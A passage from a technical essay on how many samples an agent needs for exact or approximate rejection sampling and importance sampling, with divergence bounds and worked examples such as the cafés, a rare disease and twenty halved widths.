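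That is true for a fixed U*, but a finer division can force the agent to raise U*. Suppose the third café has two dishes that the diner would order equally often by habit, worth 2 and 3.58. At α = ln 2 their weights are 4 and 12, which average to 8, so the café as a whole is still worth 3 and Z is still 2. A diner who tests cafés can keep U* = 3 and needs four draws on average. A diner who tests individual dishes has to raise U* to 3.58, the value of the better dish, and needs six. The number of options has no effect in itself, but dividing an option can reveal one worth more than the whole, and U* must be at least as high as the value of the best option.

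These formulas also fit the million-policy simulation by Ortega and colleagues, who ran the sampler 300 times at each value of α. At α = 50, the mean is about 100 draws, and the middle 80 percent of the geometric distribution lies between 11 and 227 draws.

The mean number of draws in their simulation is about 2α, twice the figure for evenly spread utilities, because they squared evenly spread numbers to get the utilities. Squaring pushes most of the utilities towards zero, so only 5.1 percent of the policies have a utility above 0.9, compared with 10 percent under an even spread. At α = 50, the agent therefore needs about as many draws as an agent with evenly spread utilities at α = 100, and it moves about the same distance from its prior, 3.6 nats.

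More generally, how fast the mean number of draws grows with α depends on how much prior probability lies near the best utility. Suppose the prior probability of landing within t of the best utility is proportional to t^k for small t. For large α, the mean number of draws then grows like α^k, and the second term of the identity approaches k nats. Even spacing corresponds to k = 1 and the ten-part plan to k = 10. If the agent is setting a single dial and the utility is 1 − x², where the position x runs from −1 to 1, k is one half. Many positions near the peak are almost as good as the best, so the agent needs 11 draws on average at α = 100.

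Sampling is much harder when utilities have a bell-shaped distribution, because the best option lies far out in a thin tail. Suppose a million options have equal prior probabilities and normally distributed utilities, measured in standard deviations, and the best lies 4.9 above the mean. With U* = 4.9, the agent needs about 80 draws at α = 1 and about 2,400 at α = 2, while the lower bound exp(KL) is only 1.6 and 7.4, respectively. The shortfall is still 2.9 at α = 2, so over this range the expected number of draws grows roughly exponentially with α, as Braun and Ortega write, even though the aspiration level is exactly right. The number levels off only as it approaches a million.

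### Rejection sampling in Bayesian inference

In *When are probabilistic programs probably computationally tractable?*, a 2010 workshop paper, Cameron Freer, Vikash Mansinghka and Daniel Roy studied how much computation it takes to sample from a Bayesian posterior by rejection. Chatterjee and Diaconis, in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2015), credit them with finding a connection to the KL divergence and note that it resembles their own result that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, which weights samples instead of rejecting them.

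The connection is simplest when the agent tests hypotheses by simulating the evidence and looking for a match. Each draw is then a hypothesis paired with simulated data. The sampler keeps every pair whose data match the evidence and rejects the rest, so the accepted pairs follow the prior over pairs, restricted to those that match. The bound is exact for a target of this kind, so the mean number of draws equals exp(KL), with the divergence measured over pairs. It also equals one divided by the prior probability of the observed data.

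The divergence over hypotheses alone is smaller. For this kind of test the acceptance chance of a hypothesis is its likelihood L(x), so the identity becomes

ln E[N] = KL(P||Q) + E_P[−ln L(x)]

The KL divergence here measures how far the evidence moves the agent's beliefs. The other term measures how unpredictable the data remain even for someone who holds the right hypothesis. It raises the number of samples because the agent has to reproduce that noise by chance. In the coin example, the posterior for the bias is only 0.75 nats from the prior, which gives a lower bound of 2.1 draws. Matching the number of heads takes 11 draws, and matching the exact sequence takes 495.

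A data set with probability p comes up a fraction p of the time and takes 1/p draws on average to match, so it contributes exactly 1 to the average number of draws over all possible data sets. That average therefore equals the number of data sets that can occur, however likely each one is. Freer and colleagues use a diagnostic model with 11 diseases and 7 symptoms, each either present or absent. If all 2^7 combinations of symptoms are possible and real patients follow the model, a program that simulates patients until one matches the real patient on all seven symptoms needs 128 draws on average. The number is far lower for patients with common combinations and far higher for those with rare ones.

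The expected number of draws grows very quickly with the amount of data. Freer and colleagues also describe a program that learns how the diseases and symptoms depend on one another by generating random models until one reproduces the complete records of past patients. Each record has 18 yes-or-no entries. For ten patients, the average number of draws is 2^180, or about 1.5 × 10^54. Freer and colleagues do not expect the program to finish in a reasonable time for any appreciable number of records, but they note that other algorithms approximate the same posterior reasonably well in practice.

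Improbable data also slow some of those other algorithms. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2016), in *Quantifying the probable approximation error of probabilistic inference programs*, tested several on a network of 25 possible causes and 35 findings. Each cause had a prior probability of 0.001, and all 35 findings were present. Methods that proposed new values from the prior approached the posterior much more slowly than methods whose proposals took the findings into account. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka attribute the difficulty to the low probability of the data under the prior, which also determines the expected number of samples for a rejection sampler that has to match the data.

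## Whether another method could use fewer samples

Proposals that take the evidence into account can speed up inference, so rejection sampling may need more samples than the problem requires. How many samples an agent can save depends on what it can do besides draw from its prior. It may only be able to choose among its draws, it may be able to score any option it names, or it may be able to analyse a full description of the model.

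### Choosing among prior draws

The diner should end up at the third café 40 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of draws from habit produce it. If the diner makes E[N] draws per lunch on average, the third café comes up an average of 0.1 × E[N] times per lunch. It has to come up at least once in every lunch that ends there, so 0.1 × E[N] must be at least 0.4. No stopping rule can therefore average fewer than four draws, which is the rejection sampler's average.

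Goc and Flamich prove this for any prior and target. Let X_k be the kth draw and N the number of the draw that the agent accepts. For any option x,

P(x) = Σ Pr(N = k, X_k = x) ≤ Σ Pr(N ≥ k, X_k = x) = Σ Pr(N ≥ k) Q(x) = E[N] Q(x)

where the sums run over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The left-hand equality holds because the accepted draw follows the target. The inequality holds because an agent that stops at draw k has got as far as draw k. The agent decides whether to make draw k before seeing it, so the decision is independent of what the draw turns out to be, and the joint probability splits into a product. Finally, the probabilities Pr(N ≥ k) add up to E[N]. Dividing by Q(x) gives E[N] ≥ P(x)/Q(x) for every option, including the one with the largest density ratio, so

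E[N] ≥ exp(maximum divergence)

When the options are continuous, the proof uses small sets of options instead of single ones. A rejection sampler with the tightest ceiling meets the bound exactly, so no other stopping rule uses fewer samples on average.

Letac (1975), in *On Building Random Variables of a Given Distribution*, asked how to choose a stopping time so that the last draw has a given distribution, and Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, credits Letac with an earlier version of the bound. Liu and Verdú (2018), in *Rejection Sampling and Noncausal Sampling Under Moment Constraints*, proved an asymptotic version. For s between 0 and 1, they found that the average of N^s grows roughly like exp(sD), where D is the Rényi divergence of order 1/(1 − s). As s approaches 1, N^s approaches N and the order goes to infinity, which gives the maximum divergence.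 Goc and Flamich's theorem holds without taking a limit, for a single sample from any pair of distributions.

The theorem limits only the mean number of draws, and samplers with the same mean can have very different run times. Greedy rejection sampling accepts every candidate as early as the target allows. At the first draw, the diner always accepts the second and third cafés and accepts the first café half the time. The first two cafés then have their full target probability of 0.3 each, while the third has 0.1 of its 0.4. From the second draw on, the diner accepts only the third café. This rule ends 70 percent of runs at the first draw, compared with 25 percent for the ordinary sampler. The other 30 percent take ten more draws on average, so the mean is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same as the ordinary sampler's. For a 99 percent chance of finishing, the greedy diner needs 34 draws instead of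 17. The greedy diner also has to know the exact density ratios, which requires knowing Z.

A greedy sampler can work even when the ratio of posterior to prior density has no ceiling. *Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (Flamich, 2023) describes one that uses exp(maximum divergence) samples on average, and proves that it stops with probability one. For two normal distributions with the same width and different centres, it returns an exact draw after a finite number of samples, but the average number is infinite.

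### Looking ahead before choosing

An agent could also keep drawing after seeing a good candidate and go back to it later. Goc and Flamich extend their theorem to samplers that can return any draw they have examined, provided that the decision to continue depends only on the draws examined so far. The café argument still works, because the returned café must be among those examined. They also cover agents that choose the order in which they examine the draws. They only conjecture that the bound extends to samplers whose choice depends on the entire infinite sequence of draws, which no agent could examine.

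The best-known sampler that looks ahead is the Poisson functional representation, due to Cheuk Ting Li and Abbas El Gamal. It gives each draw an arrival time, which is a running total of random waits averaging one unit. Each draw's score is its arrival time divided by the option's density ratio, and the sampler returns the draw with the lowest score. Suppose the diner's first draw is the second café, with ratio 1, at time 0.7. Its score is 0.7, but the diner cannot stop yet, because the third café has ratio 4 and would score 0.6 if it came up at time 2.4. The diner can be sure that no later draw will score lower only after time 2.8.

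*Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (Hill, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) uses a formula for this method that places the chosen café at position 2.3 in the sequence on average. The diner still has to examine four draws on average to identify it, so looking ahead lowers the position of the chosen draw but doesn't reduce the number of draws examined.

The position matters in data compression, where researchers developed most of these results. A sender and a receiver share one sequence of random draws, and the sender transmits only the position of the chosen one. Hill and colleagues report that the average message needs between KL and KL + log2(KL + 2) + 3 bits, where KL is the KL divergence in bits. Sending the position therefore takes about KL bits, but finding the chosen draw takes exp(maximum divergence) draws.

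Goc and Flamich present their theorem as tightening a lower bound of exp(KL) that they attribute to Agustsson and Theis (2020), but the result in that paper, *Universally Quantized Neural Compression*, is about the computing time of an agent that has a description of the target. For an agent that can only select among draws, Goc and Flamich's theorem does imply the exp(KL) bound, because the maximum divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

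### Scoring any option by name

An agent that can specify options directly does not have to sample them from its prior. How much this helps depends on whether one option's score gives information about the others.

Take n options with equal prior probability, of which m are acceptable and the rest are worthless. The target is uniform over the acceptable ones, so every acceptable option has a density ratio of n/m, or 1/p, where p is the acceptable fraction. A rejection sampler needs 1/p draws on average. An agent that works through the options in random order without repeating any needs

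(n + 1)/(m + 1)

queries on average. With 10 acceptable options among 1,000, that is 91 queries instead of 100. With only one it is about 500 instead of 1,000, and the saving is never more than about half.

If the acceptable options are scattered at random, choosing the order of checks more cleverly doesn't help. Checking an unacceptable option rules out only that option and leaves all the unchecked ones equally likely to be acceptable. The agent therefore needs on the order of 1/p queries, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

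A quantum computer can find an acceptable option with fewer queries by using a search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The algorithm starts from a superposition of all the options. Each option has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of observing that option. If only one of n options is acceptable, its amplitude starts at 1/√n, and each query raises it by about 2/√n at first. About 0.79√n queries bring it close to 1. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1997) proved that quantum search cannot improve on the square root by more than a constant factor.

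The table shows the average number of tries needed to find the one acceptable option among 2^k, where k is both the number of hidden bits and the KL divergence in bits. The last column gives the number of queries in a Grover search.

| Hidden bits | Prior draws | Named options, no repeats | Quantum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 5.2 × 10^5 | 800 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 5.5 × 10^11 | 8.2 × 10^5 |
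| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^11 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

In *Quantum Rejection Sampling*, Ozols, Roetteler and Roland (2012) extended the speed-up from search to sampling. Their method turns a superposition weighted by the prior into one weighted by the target. For an exact result, the number of times the agent must run its prior falls from M to about √M, which is equivalent to halving the maximum divergence. That number is still exponential in the divergence, and the agent must run its prior as a quantum program. Ordinary random draws, such as ideas that come to mind one at a time, would not be enough.

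### Using the shape of the problem

In most real problems, neighbouring options have similar scores. For example, a diner who finds one dish too salty learns something about the rest of the menu. An agent that knows how the scores are arranged can do better than both the bound on selecting among draws and the bound on queries would allow.

Suppose an agent has a million options, equally probable under the prior, and knows that the scores never increase down the list. It scores options 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288, which takes 20 queries. The score of option 4 is then an upper limit for options 4 to 7, the score of option 8 is one for options 8 to 15, and so on. The agent draws candidates in proportion to their limits, and accepts each with probability equal to its score divided by its limit. The limits add up to at most twice the total of the true scores, so the agent accepts at least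 half of its candidates on average. It therefore needs at most 22 queries on average, even if nearly all of the target probability is on one option and a sampler that draws from the prior would need close to a million.

Goc and Flamich's theorem does not apply here because the agent draws its candidates from the staircase, not the prior. The query bound does not apply because each score limits many others. Chewi, Gerber and colleagues (2022) study how many queries an exact sampler needs for various classes of discrete distributions in *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time*. Their algorithms use the distribution's known shape to sample in sublinear time.

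Flamich's branch-and-bound sampler discards a region of the prior after each rejection. It applies when the options lie on a line and the density ratio has a single peak. Each draw gets an arrival time, and the agent accepts the first draw whose time falls below a limit that rises with the density ratio. Suppose the agent rejects a draw to the left of the peak. Everything further left has a lower density ratio, and so a lower limit, while later draws have later arrival times. No later draw from that region could be accepted, so the agent stops drawing from it.

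A cut at a random point leaves, on average, at most three quarters of the remaining prior probability. The region still in play therefore shrinks exponentially, and the mean number of draws is at most

KL(P||Q) / ln(4/3) + a constant

or about 3.5 draws per nat. Take a target with the same centre as a normal prior and a millionth of its width. The maximum divergence is 13.8 nats and the KL divergence 13.3 nats. Ordinary rejection sampling needs a million draws on average, and branch-and-bound needs at most 46 plus the constant. In one of Flamich's experiments, the KL divergence stayed at 2 bits while the maximum divergence increased. The number of draws stayed the same, while for A* coding, the best earlier method, it kept growing.

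To use this method, the agent must know where the peak is, be able to draw from any stretch of the prior, and know the density ratios exactly, including Z. It must also calculate the limit on arrival times, which involves integrals over both distributions. With several peaks or several dimensions, the agent can still divide up the space, but it must then know how likely each part is to contain the accepted option, which requires another sum of the kind that a bounded agent cannot compute. Flamich left open whether an efficient method exists for problems in several dimensions.

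Algebraic structure helps in some of those problems. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation*, simulate random errors on a string of n bits by combining rejection sampling with polar codes, a type of error-correcting code. Their average computing time grows like n^1.5 log n, whereas many methods that search through unstructured draws take exponential time. Agustsson and Theis simulate uniform noise. Their sender subtracts a random offset from each number and rounds the result, the receiver adds the offset back, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of values. Both methods were designed for compression and work only for particular kinds of noise.

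An agent often does not know the shape well enough to skip regions safely, but it can still learn a better prior or move towards the target in stages.

### Analysing the full model

An agent with a full description of its model may not need to draw from the prior at all. For example, the posterior for the coin with 8 heads in 10 tosses is a beta distribution, which any statistics package can sample directly. No lower bound on prior draws applies to such an agent, but it is limited by computing time, which appears to be prohibitive for some models.

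Belief networks describe many variables by giving the probability of each one conditional on a few others. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, in polynomial time.

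The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The network has n yes-or-no variables, each decided by a fair coin, and a final variable that is true when the others satisfy a given formula. The final variable's probability is above zero only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so calculating that probability shows whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If the agent observes that the final variable is true, the posterior is uniform over the satisfying assignments, so a single posterior sample also provides a solution. When there is exactly one solution, the divergence is n bits, and rejection sampling amounts to guessing assignments until one works.

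Dagum and Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-hard* that even estimating a posterior probability to within an error just under one half is NP-hard. Suppose an agent could make such estimates for a formula that has a solution. It would estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is satisfied, and set the variable to true if the estimate is above one half and to false otherwise. If the variable has the same value in every solution, the true probability is 0 or 1, so the estimate falls on the correct side of one half. If both values are possible, either choice is safe. The agent could find a solution by repeating this for each variable in turn, keeping the values already set.

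Agustsson and Theis consider an agent that must produce approximate samples, within a total variation distance of 1/12 of the target, given a description of the target and unlimited draws from the prior. Their example is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that defines a probability distribution over strings of M bits. With a uniform prior over these strings, the KL divergence is at most M bits. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had already shown that these machines cannot be approximately simulated in time polynomial in M unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly. Draws from the prior do not help, because they are uniform random strings, which a randomised algorithm can generate itself.

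Agustsson and Theis conclude that, unless RP = NP, no general method runs in time polynomial in the KL divergence. This result is weaker than the exp(KL) bound that Goc and Flamich attribute to them. It concerns running time, not the number of draws, and it rules out only polynomial growth, so a method whose running time grew like exp(√KL) would not contradict it.

NP-hardness also describes the worst case. If the links in a belief network form a tree, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, however improbable the evidence. An agent might hope that hard cases are rare in practice.

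One-way functions would rule out that hope. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, even on typical inputs. Suppose someone picks a string x of k random bits and shows the agent y = f(x). The prior is uniform over the 2^k strings, and the likelihood is 1 for strings that f maps to y and 0 otherwise. If m strings fit, the posterior is uniform over them, and the ratio of posterior to prior on each is 2^k/m. The KL divergence and the maximum divergence are therefore both k − log2 m bits, or k bits if only one string fits.

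A rejection sampler that tests a billion strings a second takes about 18 minutes on average with 40 hidden bits, and 38 million years with 80. The agent has the complete code for f, and the evidence may determine x completely, so it does not lack information. An approximate sampler would not help either, because one within total variation distance 1/12 of the posterior would return a correct string at least 11 times out of 12.

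Even for a one-way function, there may be a faster way to find an input than guessing. The definition rules out polynomial-time methods that succeed on more than a negligible fraction of inputs, but it allows methods that are much faster than trying every string. For example, multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function, and known factoring algorithms take far fewer steps than trying every possible factor.

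These limits on computing time depend on unproved conjectures. The limit for exact inference assumes that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The limit for randomised approximation assumes that RP ≠ NP, which is at least as strong. The existence of one-way functions would imply that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Proving that the time must grow exponentially requires a further assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, under which some logic puzzles take time exponential in the number of variables.

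If P equals NP, an agent with the code for f could recover x in polynomial time, and every candidate one-way function would fail. The limits would still hold for agents that can only select among prior draws, or only query scores without knowing how they are arranged.

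## Getting close with a fixed number of samples

An agent with a deadline can't keep sampling until a candidate is accepted, so it draws n samples from its prior and must choose one to act on. Its choice usually won't follow the target distribution exactly, and the error depends on n and on how much the density ratio between the target and the prior varies.

Total variation distance suits this problem because the agent acts only once. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an error of ε changes the expected utility by at most ε. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, give another interpretation. An observer sees one action and must guess whether it came from the target or the approximation, each equally likely beforehand. The best guess is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, which is 52.5 percent when ε is 5 percent.

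### How far n draws can take the agent

Let R be the distribution of the chosen draw and A any event. Then

R(A) = Σ Pr(draw i is chosen and lies in A) ≤ Σ Pr(draw i lies in A) = n Q(A)

where the sums run over the n draws. Block and Polyanskiy use this short argument as the basis of their lower bounds. It holds for every rule, including rules that compare all the draws before choosing. Whatever the agent does, no event can be more than n times as probable in its output as it was under the prior.

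The density ratio of the output to the prior is therefore at most n, so the maximum divergence and the KL divergence from the prior are both at most ln n. With a thousand draws, an agent can move at most 6.9 nats from its prior, and with a million, at most 13.8. Doubling the number of draws raises this limit by 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Wherever the target probability of an option exceeds n times its prior probability, the output must fall short by at least the difference. Adding up these shortfalls gives a lower limit on the error:

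error ≥ Σ max{0, P(x) − n Q(x)}

The right-hand side is the amount by which the target exceeds n times the prior. With two draws, for example, the diner ends up at the third café at most 20 percent of the time. The target is 40 percent, so the error is at least 0.2.

The cap is slightly too high, because it counts a lunch twice if the third café comes up in both draws. The café comes up at least once in 19 percent of pairs, so the error is at least 0.21. With five draws, it comes up at least once 41 percent of the time, and a diner who looks at all five before choosing can match the target exactly with a suitable rule. The ordinary rejection sampler does worse with five draws, since it rejects all of them 24 percent of the time.

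### Giving up on the highest density ratios

Block and Polyanskiy adapt the rejection sampler to a fixed budget of n draws. The agent picks a ceiling M below the largest density ratio and rejects every option whose ratio is above M. It applies the usual test to the rest, and if all n draws fail, it returns one of them at random. The error comes from the target probability of the options above the ceiling and from the chance that all n draws fail. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a 2025 paper on language models, adapts the resulting bound to choosing among N answers.

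Flamich and Wells keep the options above the ceiling and clip them, as Eikema and colleagues do. They find that if the clipped sampler makes c draws on average, its error is exactly

Σ max{0, P(x) − c Q(x)}

This is the same expression as the lower limit above, with the mean number of draws in place of the budget. They also prove that no sampler with the same mean can have a smaller error, provided that it uses the draws it has examined to decide when to stop. For a diner who makes 2.5 draws on average, the error is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

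So the agent can reach an error of ε with the fewest draws by using the c at which the excess equals ε. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, it needs more, because it must also avoid running out. Multiplying c by 4.6 (ln 100) keeps the chance of running out below 1 percent.

The agent needs exact density ratios, and therefore the sum Z, to choose the ceiling for a given error. Flamich and Wells also describe a method that needs only unnormalised scores. It runs the Poisson functional representation but stops after n draws, so the result differs from an exact sample only if the full procedure would have selected a later draw.

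### What a divergence guarantees

Finding the excess takes detailed knowledge of both distributions. Suppose that only the KL divergence is known. If the target puts probability ε on options with a log density ratio of ℓ, those options contribute εℓ to the divergence. A divergence of KL therefore leaves room for log ratios of roughly KL/ε on that part of the target. Flamich and Wells make this precise by proving that the excess at c is at most KL/ln c. A mean of

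exp(KL/ε)

draws is therefore always enough for an error of ε. At a KL divergence of one nat and an error of 5 percent, this is e^20, or 490 million.

Block and Polyanskiy had earlier proved a bound of the same form for a fixed budget:

n = (2/(1 − ε)) ln(2/ε) exp(4KL/ε)

It gives 4 × 10^35 draws for the same one-nat problem. Flamich and Wells reduce this to about 5 billion for an agent that knows the exact ratios. For an agent with only unnormalised scores, they prove that exp((KL + 1.06)/ε) draws are enough, which is 8 × 10^17 here.

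The division by ε is unavoidable if the guarantee has to cover every pair of distributions. For any n, Block and Polyanskiy take an event with prior probability ε/n and target probability 2ε. After n draws, the output falls in this event with probability at most ε, so the error is at least ε, while the KL divergence is only about 2ε ln(2n). Solving for n shows that some targets within a given KL divergence need at least ½ exp(KL/(2ε)) draws, which is 11,000 in the one-nat problem.

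These examples change with n, but a second theorem by Block and Polyanskiy shows that a fixed target can also stay hard as n grows. They construct a fixed prior and target for which the error falls only slightly faster than 1/ln n, so halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of draws.

Other divergences give much better guarantees. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under the target, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio and not its logarithm, a target with a small chi-squared divergence cannot put much probability on very large ratios. Block and Polyanskiy show that the number of draws needed is then of order χ²/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the error only doubles the cost. For the Rényi divergence D of order λ, with λ above 1, the number is of order

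exp(D) / ε^(1/(λ − 1))

At λ = 3, the number of samples needed grows with the square root of 1/ε. As λ goes to infinity, it depends on ε only through the logarithmic factor and otherwise matches the number needed for exact sampling.

In the café example, reaching an error of 10 percent takes three draws on average. Flamich and Wells's inequality guarantees that 6.3 draws are enough if we know only the chi-squared divergence, which is 1.05, and that 32 are enough if we know only the KL divergence.

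The total variation distance between prior and target does not by itself guarantee that more samples will reduce the error. If the target puts 5 percent of its probability on a café that has zero probability under the diner's habit, which is the prior, the error stays at least 5 percent however many samples the diner draws.

### Estimating an average

Sometimes an agent wants an average under the target and not a single draw from it. For instance, a doctor may want the expected cost of waiting a week. Importance sampling estimates the target average of a quantity h from n prior draws by weighting each draw by its density ratio:

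estimate = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Chatterjee and Diaconis asked how large n has to be. Their answer depends on the log density ratio of an option drawn from the target. Its mean is the KL divergence, but the theorem also includes its fluctuations around that mean. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

mean absolute error ≤ ‖h‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr[log ratio > KL + t/2])

where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h under the target and the probability is also under the target. If the log ratio typically fluctuates by s nats, both terms are small once t is several times larger than s.

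The other half of the theorem covers samples that are too small. Take h = 1, whose true average is 1, and let n = exp(KL − t). Then for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(estimate ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr[log ratio ≤ KL − t/2] / (1 − δ)

When t is much larger than the fluctuations, the estimate is almost certainly well below 1. So about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient, to within a factor of exp(a few times s).

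The shortfall occurs because the density ratio averages 1 under the prior, so a prior draw has a ratio above a with probability at most 1/a. Among exp(KL − t) draws, the chance that any has a log ratio above KL − t/2 is therefore at most e^(−t/2). If the log ratio is concentrated near its mean under the target, most of the target lies above that level, and the agent almost never sees any of it. An agent that has to pick one of its draws has the same problem, because it cannot pick an option it never drew.

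An agent that does not know Z can divide the weights by their sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this method needs about as many draws as when Z is known, and can fail badly with fewer. In the case just described, the agent becomes nearly certain that the answer is among the options with low ratios, even if their true probability is close to zero.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) explains the threshold with an argument similar to the n-fold cap. Weights on n draws can differ from equal weights by a KL divergence of at most ln n, or a chi-squared divergence of at most n − 1, and both limits are reached when one draw has all the weight. If the target's divergence from the prior exceeds the corresponding limit, n weighted draws cannot represent the target.

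For the choice posterior, the log density ratio is αU(x) − ln Z, so its standard deviation under the target is α times that of utility. For the ten-part plan at α = 10, this standard deviation is 3.2 nats, and reaching an error of 5 percent takes 21 million draws, about 46 times exp(KL).

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the usual calculation, based on the variance of the estimate, often gives far more draws than necessary. In one of their examples, the prior is the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a biased coin. With N = 100 and a bias of 0.7, choosing a single draw with an error of 5 percent takes about 930,000 draws. The variance calculation gives 2.8 million and exp(KL) is 3,700, so the variance is the better guide at this size. Their point holds for larger problems. With N = 10,000, the same error takes about e^887 draws, which is much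 closer to exp(KL), at e^823, than to the e^1484 from the variance calculation.

Several papers have since refined the threshold. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) study sequences of increasingly hard problems and show that the relative error vanishes exactly when the density ratio of an option drawn from the target, divided by n, tends to zero in probability. This explains why exp(KL) draws are often too few. The condition requires n to exceed nearly all the ratios of options drawn from the target, but if the log ratio is roughly symmetric around its mean, about half of those ratios are above exp(KL).

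Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, note that the variance of the log density ratio determines how sharp the threshold is. They also give an example in which the sampling distribution is a normal with variance 1/2 and the target is a standard normal restricted to values above some cut-off. The density ratio grows so fast in the tail that the chi-squared divergence is infinite, but the KL divergence is finite and the theorem still applies.

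All of these results fix the evidence in advance. González, Elvira and Míguez (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Bayesian Inference*, instead average over the data that the model would generate. For several classes of models, including sensors with a limited range, they find that the error grows at most polynomially with the number of unknowns. Their analysis fixes the number of observations, which limits how much the agent can learn, so strong evidence still requires exponentially many samples.

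An agent may be unable to tell from its draws that it has too few. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a prior that is uniform over many options and a target that puts about half its probability on one of them. Until that option comes up, every draw has the same density ratio and therefore the same weight. With a million options, exp(KL) is only 500, but the agent needs about 450,000 draws to choose with an error of 5 percent. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a common test, which stops sampling when the estimated variance is small, will probably stop by a sample size that does not depend on the problem.

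### Twenty dimensions and one rare disease

Suppose an agent has a normal prior for each of 20 independent quantities, and the evidence halves the standard deviation of each one without changing its mean. The ratio of posterior to prior density is largest at the mean, where each quantity contributes a factor of 2. An exact sampler therefore needs 2^20 (about 1,050,000) draws on average. The KL divergence is ln 2 − 3/8 = 0.318 nats per quantity and 6.36 nats in total, so exp(KL) is about 580.

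The table gives the smallest mean number of draws for each error, calculated from the excess formula.

| Error | Mean draws |
|---|---|
| 50% | 275 |
| 38% | 580 |
| 10% | 4,700 |
| 5% | 9,000 |
| 1% | 26,500 |
| 0 | 1,048,576 |

Allowing an error of 5 percent cuts the number of draws needed by a factor of more than 100. The ratio comes close to a million only where all 20 quantities are near their centres, which almost never happens under the target. Half the target's probability lies where the ratio is below 750. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, about 50,000 are enough for the same error, including the allowance for running out of draws.

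With exp(KL) = 580 draws, the error is still 38 percent, so this number is the right order of magnitude only for a very rough approximation. It is a far better guide than the worst-case bound exp(KL/ε), which gives 10^55 draws for an error of 5 percent, vastly more than exact sampling needs. The chi-squared divergence is about 3,900, which guarantees that 39,000 draws are enough.

Now suppose a doctor considers a disease with a prior probability of exp(−10), about one in 22,000. A test result raises it to 10 percent and leaves the other diagnoses in their old proportions. The KL divergence is

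0.1 ln(0.1/e^(−10)) + 0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − e^(−10))) ≈ 0.77 − 0.09 = 0.67

so exp(KL) is about 2. But a doctor who makes two draws will think of the disease at most once in 11,000 cases, and the error is almost the full 10 percent. For an error under 5 percent, the disease has to come up in at least 5 percent of her conclusions. By the n-fold cap, this takes at least 0.05 × e^10 ≈ 1,100 draws. An exact sampler needs 2,200 on average.

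The gap between exp(KL) and the number of draws needed widens as the disease becomes rarer under the prior. If the prior probability is exp(−100) and the target probability is still 10 percent, exp(KL) is about 16,000, but getting the error under 5 percent takes at least 10^42 draws. The disease has a log density ratio of 97.7 nats, but it adds only a tenth of that to the KL divergence, which weights each outcome's log ratio by its target probability.

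### When the KL divergence is the right exponent

The table compares four of the examples. The fluctuation is the standard deviation of the log density ratio under the target.

| Target | KL (nats) | Fluctuation (nats) | exp(KL) | Mean draws, 5% error | Mean draws, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.67 | 2.3 | 2 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 20 halved widths | 6.4 | 2.4 | 580 | 9,000 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
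| 100 tosses | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 9.3 × 10^5 | 4.1 × 10^14 |
| Ten-part plan | 13.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 2.1 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^10 |

The fluctuations are similar in size for the rare disease and the 20 halved widths, but they are more than three times the KL divergence in the first example and well under half of it in the second. The KL divergence approximates the exponent well when the fluctuations are small relative to it. This happens when the gap between prior and target consists of many small, independent pieces, because the divergence then grows with the number of pieces and the fluctuations grow with the square root of that number. With 2,000 halved widths instead of 20, exact sampling takes e^1386 draws, and sampling with an error of 5 percent takes about e^675. The KL divergence is 636 nats, which is within 6 percent of the exponent for 5 percent error, while the maximum divergence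 is about twice that exponent.

The KL divergence is also right when the target is the prior restricted to some set of options, as with the doctor's perfect test for a cold, because the log density ratio is then constant across that set.

The estimate exp(KL) is misleading when the target mixes ordinary options with a few that the prior almost never produces. It can be too high or too low. For example, if a disease has a prior probability of exp(−1,000) and a target probability of 4 percent, exp(KL) is about 10^17, but a doctor who accepts an error of 5 percent in total variation distance needs only one draw, because she can ignore the disease. Whether she should ignore it depends on how much harm a missed case would do, which neither the KL divergence nor the total variation distance measures.

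## Deciding how many samples are worth drawing

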